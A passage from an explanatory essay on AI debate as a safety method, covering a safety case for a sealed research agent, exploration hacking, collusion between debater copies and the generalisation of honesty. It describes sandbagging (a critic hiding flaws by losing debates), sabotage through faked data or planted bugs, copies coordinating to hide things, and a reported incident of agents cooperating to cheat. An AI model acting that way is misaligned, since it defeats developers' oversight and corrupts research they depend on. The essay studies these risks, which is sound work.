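The two groups' experiments differed in all these conditions, so comparing them can't show how much each one contributed. A more informative test would keep the MATS problems and models but give the critic 100 words. If the judge still began to reject correct solutions, the word limit would not be the main explanation.

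### Training without an answer key

All of these training experiments used tasks with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics. Kenton and colleagues point out in their summary that much of what people want from AI is harder to check, and that debate would be most useful there. A weak judge may find it harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one on a question of judgment than in mathematics.

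The mathematical game may have been unusually hard for the judge because only Alice's final answer counted. A judge who learned of a flaw in her reasoning still had to work out the answer for itself. If the task were to write a sound proof or a reliable report, a single serious flaw could settle the debate.

The answer key also helped the researchers design the game. Any developer would notice a critic that wins every debate. But with a 100-word limit, a critic might win a reasonable share of debates by defeating either wrong solutions or correct ones, and without known answers a developer might not be able to tell which.

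A developer could mix some questions with known answers into training and check the judge's verdicts on those, an idea the MATS team also raises. This should reveal tricks that work on any subject, such as impersonating the judge or writing in capital letters. It might miss tricks that work only on questions whose answers are unknown, such as citing evidence the judge cannot check.

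## Would a model trained by debate be honest?

Even if the scoring worked, so that debaters earned more for correct answers than for wrong ones, a developer would still need reasons to trust the finished model. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving outlined one for debate in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*.

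Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. The agent runs in a datacentre with no outside connection. Developers send in a question, and the agent works on it for perhaps 12 hours, replacing one or two weeks of human labour. It then sends back a research paper, and the developers reset the datacentre. The main danger they consider is sabotage, in which the agent fakes data or plants a bug so that the paper misleads the company.

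The argument rests on four claims:

1. Training has brought the model close to the best possible play in the debate game.
2. A model that plays this well gives wrong answers in at most a small share of cases.
3. That share stays small while the model is in use.
4. In this setting, so few errors cannot cause unacceptable harm.

In this argument, a model is honest if its answers are correct. This definition leaves out some ordinary dishonesty, because a paper can mislead readers with true statements. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that a debate about whether a paper contains untrue claims might miss this kind of dishonesty. They do not think anyone could make the whole argument convincingly with current techniques, and they use their outline of it to identify the missing evidence.

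### Strategies the model never tries

For the first claim, a developer would want a proof that models with realistic computing power can play the game well, and signs that further training has stopped improving them. But a model can also stop improving because it never tries the best strategies. Suppose one kind of objection would win nearly every debate, but the critic has only a one in a million chance of raising it in each debate. Over 100,000 training debates, the critic has a 90% chance of never raising it. In that case, the critic's win rate will level off as if no such objection existed.

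A model could also avoid a strategy on purpose, which is called *exploration hacking*. Suppose a critic knows of a type of flaw that the developers have never noticed, and has a goal that is easier to pursue if they never notice it. If the critic wins by pointing out the flaw, training will make it point out such flaws more often. It can prevent this by keeping quiet and losing a few more debates. To do this deliberately, the critic would have to know that it was in training and predict how training would change it.

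Buhl and colleagues consider exploration hacking a major gap in their argument, because nobody knows how to rule it out. They suggest drawing many arguments from a trusted model and using the best to estimate how well the untrusted model should be able to do. They also suggest freezing Alice and continuing to train Bob against her. If her reward barely fell, they would count that as evidence that she was not exploration hacking, but it would also barely fall if Bob were holding back.

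Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a similar problem with tools from economics. They assume that an AI agent can conceal an ability but cannot fake one it lacks. A critic that makes a brilliant objection must therefore be able to find such objections, but one that makes only mediocre objections may be hiding that ability.

Ruling out exploration hacking may still be easier than detecting bad intentions. The developer only has to show that the model isn't passing up much reward, without having to define scheming. This helps only if the reward is right, since a model that explores more thoroughly under a flawed reward will find more ways to exploit it. Kenton's group saw training override a prompt that told the model to give wrong answers, but the model still gave some correct answers that training could reinforce.

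### From good play to correct answers

Debate is meant for questions without an answer key, so a developer cannot establish the second claim by marking the model's answers. Buhl and colleagues instead compare debate with an imaginary procedure that follows every argument and counter-argument to its end and uses a simulated human to judge each one. The developer would have to prove that well-played debate gives almost the same answers as this procedure, and then argue that the procedure's answers are mostly true.

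Obfuscated arguments threaten the proof because they can hide a flaw that the exhaustive procedure would reach but neither debater could find. The rest of the argument depends on human judges not making the same mistakes repeatedly, which Buhl and colleagues expect to be one of the hardest things to show. Trial debates on questions with known answers would provide some evidence about whether judges repeat their mistakes.

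The simulated judge, a model that predicts human verdicts, could also misrepresent those verdicts on purpose, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Buhl and colleagues suggest testing whether the judge model can deceive in this way, but a sufficiently capable judge might fail the test.

The procedure could give wrong answers even if every judge were reliable. A debater might switch between two meanings of a term, as in the iceberg debate, and a judge who sees only the end of one branch would not notice. Cross-examination can expose this trick, but prover-estimator debate, the protocol that Buhl and colleagues had in mind, does not. Some true claims are also hard to defend step by step. A researcher who has seen hundreds of projects may correctly sense that a new one will fail but be unable to explain why.

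### A correct reward and an honest aim

The first two claims describe how the model behaves in training, but not why. One model might give correct answers because it values the truth. Another might care about something else and give correct answers only because it expects developers to change it if it doesn't. Both models earn the same reward as long as they give the same answers, so we can't distinguish them by their reward. They might behave very differently once they believed that nobody would check an answer.

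Solving the specification problem would make the reward correct, but it would not prevent *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a model learns a different goal that happened to earn the reward in training, then pursues that goal in new situations. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of current approaches to AI safety, compares this to evolution in *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022). Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, but it did not make people want to maximise the spread of their genes. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees that AI training could go wrong in this way, but does not agree that it almost certainly will.

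Buhl and colleagues assume the model may be as badly misaligned as its training allows, rather than trying to prove that it has adopted the right aim. They rely on the third and fourth claims to limit what it can do.

### Training that continues in use

A model that behaved well only during training could change its behaviour when training ended. Buhl and colleagues therefore propose to continue training for as long as the model is in use. The developers would use debates to judge the agent's actions as well as its answers, such as by asking whether an action is the right next step in the research. After every k steps, they would update the model with the same reward as before. If the agent made mistakes on an unfamiliar task, those mistakes would be penalised in the debates.

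This limits the total harm, under some assumptions. Suppose that no single decision can cost more than ρ, that the agent makes T decisions, and that debate training leaves an error rate of ε′. Compared with an aligned system, the agent's total loss would then be at most some constant times

ρk√T + ρε′T

The first term is the loss from adapting to new situations, and the second is the loss from errors that remain even when the model plays well. If T rises from 10,000 to a million, the first term grows tenfold and the second a hundredfold. The loss per decision from adapting therefore shrinks, while the errors that debate fails to correct continue at the same rate.

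The reward is thus the weakest point, since it has to remain right on tasks the developers did not foresee. Developers would also need evidence that updates are frequent enough, that they reach every copy of the model, and that the agent cannot turn them off. Continued training could also create a new danger by making the agent able to do the same harm in fewer steps.

### When are a few errors tolerable?

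Buhl and colleagues, following Paul Christiano, call a setting *low-stakes* if a few decisions can do only a little damage. They argue that the sealed datacentre is low-stakes because effective sabotage would take several bad actions.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions in a run, of which one (0.1%) is bad on average. Suppose also that a convincing false paper requires at least ten bad actions, such as faking a result, altering the data to match, and hiding the change in its code. If bad actions occur independently, the chance of ten or more in the same run is about one in nine million.

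Suppose the same agent makes 1,000 decisions about which files may leave the datacentre, and a single wrong approval could release malicious code. With the same error rate, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an error rate of about one in 100,000. Continued training doesn't solve this problem, because the developers would correct the model only after the code had been released.

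The reassuring figure for the research agent also depends on errors being independent, but an agent attempting sabotage could choose when to make them. An average error rate of 0.1% allows 100 bad actions over 100 runs, and the agent could make all of them in one run. A developer would therefore need to limit errors within each run as well as the average error rate.

Resetting the datacentre is meant to stop the agent from spreading sabotage over several runs. But copies of the same model might coordinate without communicating, if each can work out what the others would do. Buhl and colleagues also worry that slightly misleading statements, even if not false, could add up over many papers. To support the fourth claim, they would want experts to look for the shortest route to sabotage, and ideally outsiders to check that the company follows its procedures.

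As a further safeguard, a separately trained version of the model would debate each finished paper several times, and the company would use the paper only if it passed every time. If a false paper has a 20% chance of passing one check, it has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of passing five independent ones. Shared blind spots would reduce this benefit, as they do with juries.

For high-stakes settings, Buhl and colleagues suggest applying this kind of training to possible actions before the agent takes any of them. They are far from confident that it would be enough.

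### Can copies of one model keep each other honest?

Shared blind spots are also a problem within a single debate, because in self-play Alice and Bob are the same model. If Alice has learned something false from her training data, Bob has probably learned it too. He won't challenge her mistake, even though he is rewarded for winning, because he makes the same one.

The two copies might also share an interest in hiding something. The reward sets them against each other, but any other goal the model has acquired belongs to both. Suppose both would prefer that developers never learn about a certain type of flaw. Bob loses some debates by not mentioning it, but Alice loses just as many when they swap roles. If either copy mentioned the flaw even occasionally, it would win those debates and training would reinforce that behavior, so the arrangement could last only if both avoided the subject almost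 perfectly.

There is some evidence that AI agents can cooperate against their developers' wishes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a post for the first anniversary of the book of the same name, describes groups of agents at OpenAI that coordinated to cheat on tasks in the summer of 2026. Debaters have a stronger reason not to cooperate, because each gains by exposing the other. So the incident makes collusion more plausible, but doesn't show that it would survive debate training.

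Irving replies that a well-matched opponent can prevent much of the cheating that succeeds when nobody is watching for it. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Irving gave the example of Lyndon Johnson, who as majority leader of the US Senate would watch senators come and go, then call a vote when enough of his opponents were out of the room. A rival with the same skills could have pointed this out and pressed the Senate to change its rules. This is a good reply to the worry that one clever debater will outwit everyone else, but a weaker one to the worry about shared interests, because the rival in the example wants Johnson to lose.

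Bergemann and colleagues offer some theoretical support for using agents to check one another even when their goals are unknown. In their examples, linking agents' rewards can make them compete, and scoring agents with the help of their peers can discipline them. Peer scoring works only if the agents' beliefs about each other meet certain conditions.

A developer could also use two different models, which would probably share fewer errors and goals. But this could weaken prover-estimator debate, which depends on Bob knowing what Alice knows.

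### Does honest debating carry over to other behavior?

A research agent also plans experiments, writes code and decides what to investigate, and a model that debates honestly might not do these things honestly. Irving gives the example of Sparrow, a DeepMind model that, around 2022, had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions. After the team trained it to write poetry as well, it still avoided them in factual answers but readily wrote racist poems. Irving accepts that more capable models may generalise better, but thinks developers should not count on this as much as they do.

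Yudkowsky makes a broader argument about AI training. He argues that developers can safely train a system only in situations where it is too weak to do serious damage or fool the people rating it, and that these are very different from situations where it could do something powerful. He expects the system's abilities to carry over to the powerful situations, but not its willingness to accept correction. Shah sees no strong reason to expect either success or failure, and would not be shocked if training in the safe situations alone were enough for a system to learn what people want.

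Buhl and colleagues reduce the gap by holding debates about the agent's actions. They also think that a proof of a low error rate would, in practice, be significant evidence that the model shares its developers' intentions. But they list the step from honest answers to aligned actions as an open problem.

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Irving hoped that training might be self-correcting. A model that behaves well enough when it starts helping to supervise its own training could get closer to good behavior with each round, but one that starts too far from it could get worse. He said that nobody can yet prove, even in a simplified mathematical setting, that scalable oversight would work for superintelligent models. Current models also lose accuracy after a few turns of adversarial argument, so experiments with them may reveal little about much longer debates between stronger models.

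Christiano, who also helped invent debate, is similarly cautious. According to Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, he expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but gives no single current approach a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. Irving is betting on combining scalable oversight with a better understanding of how models learn and of the personas they acquire in training.
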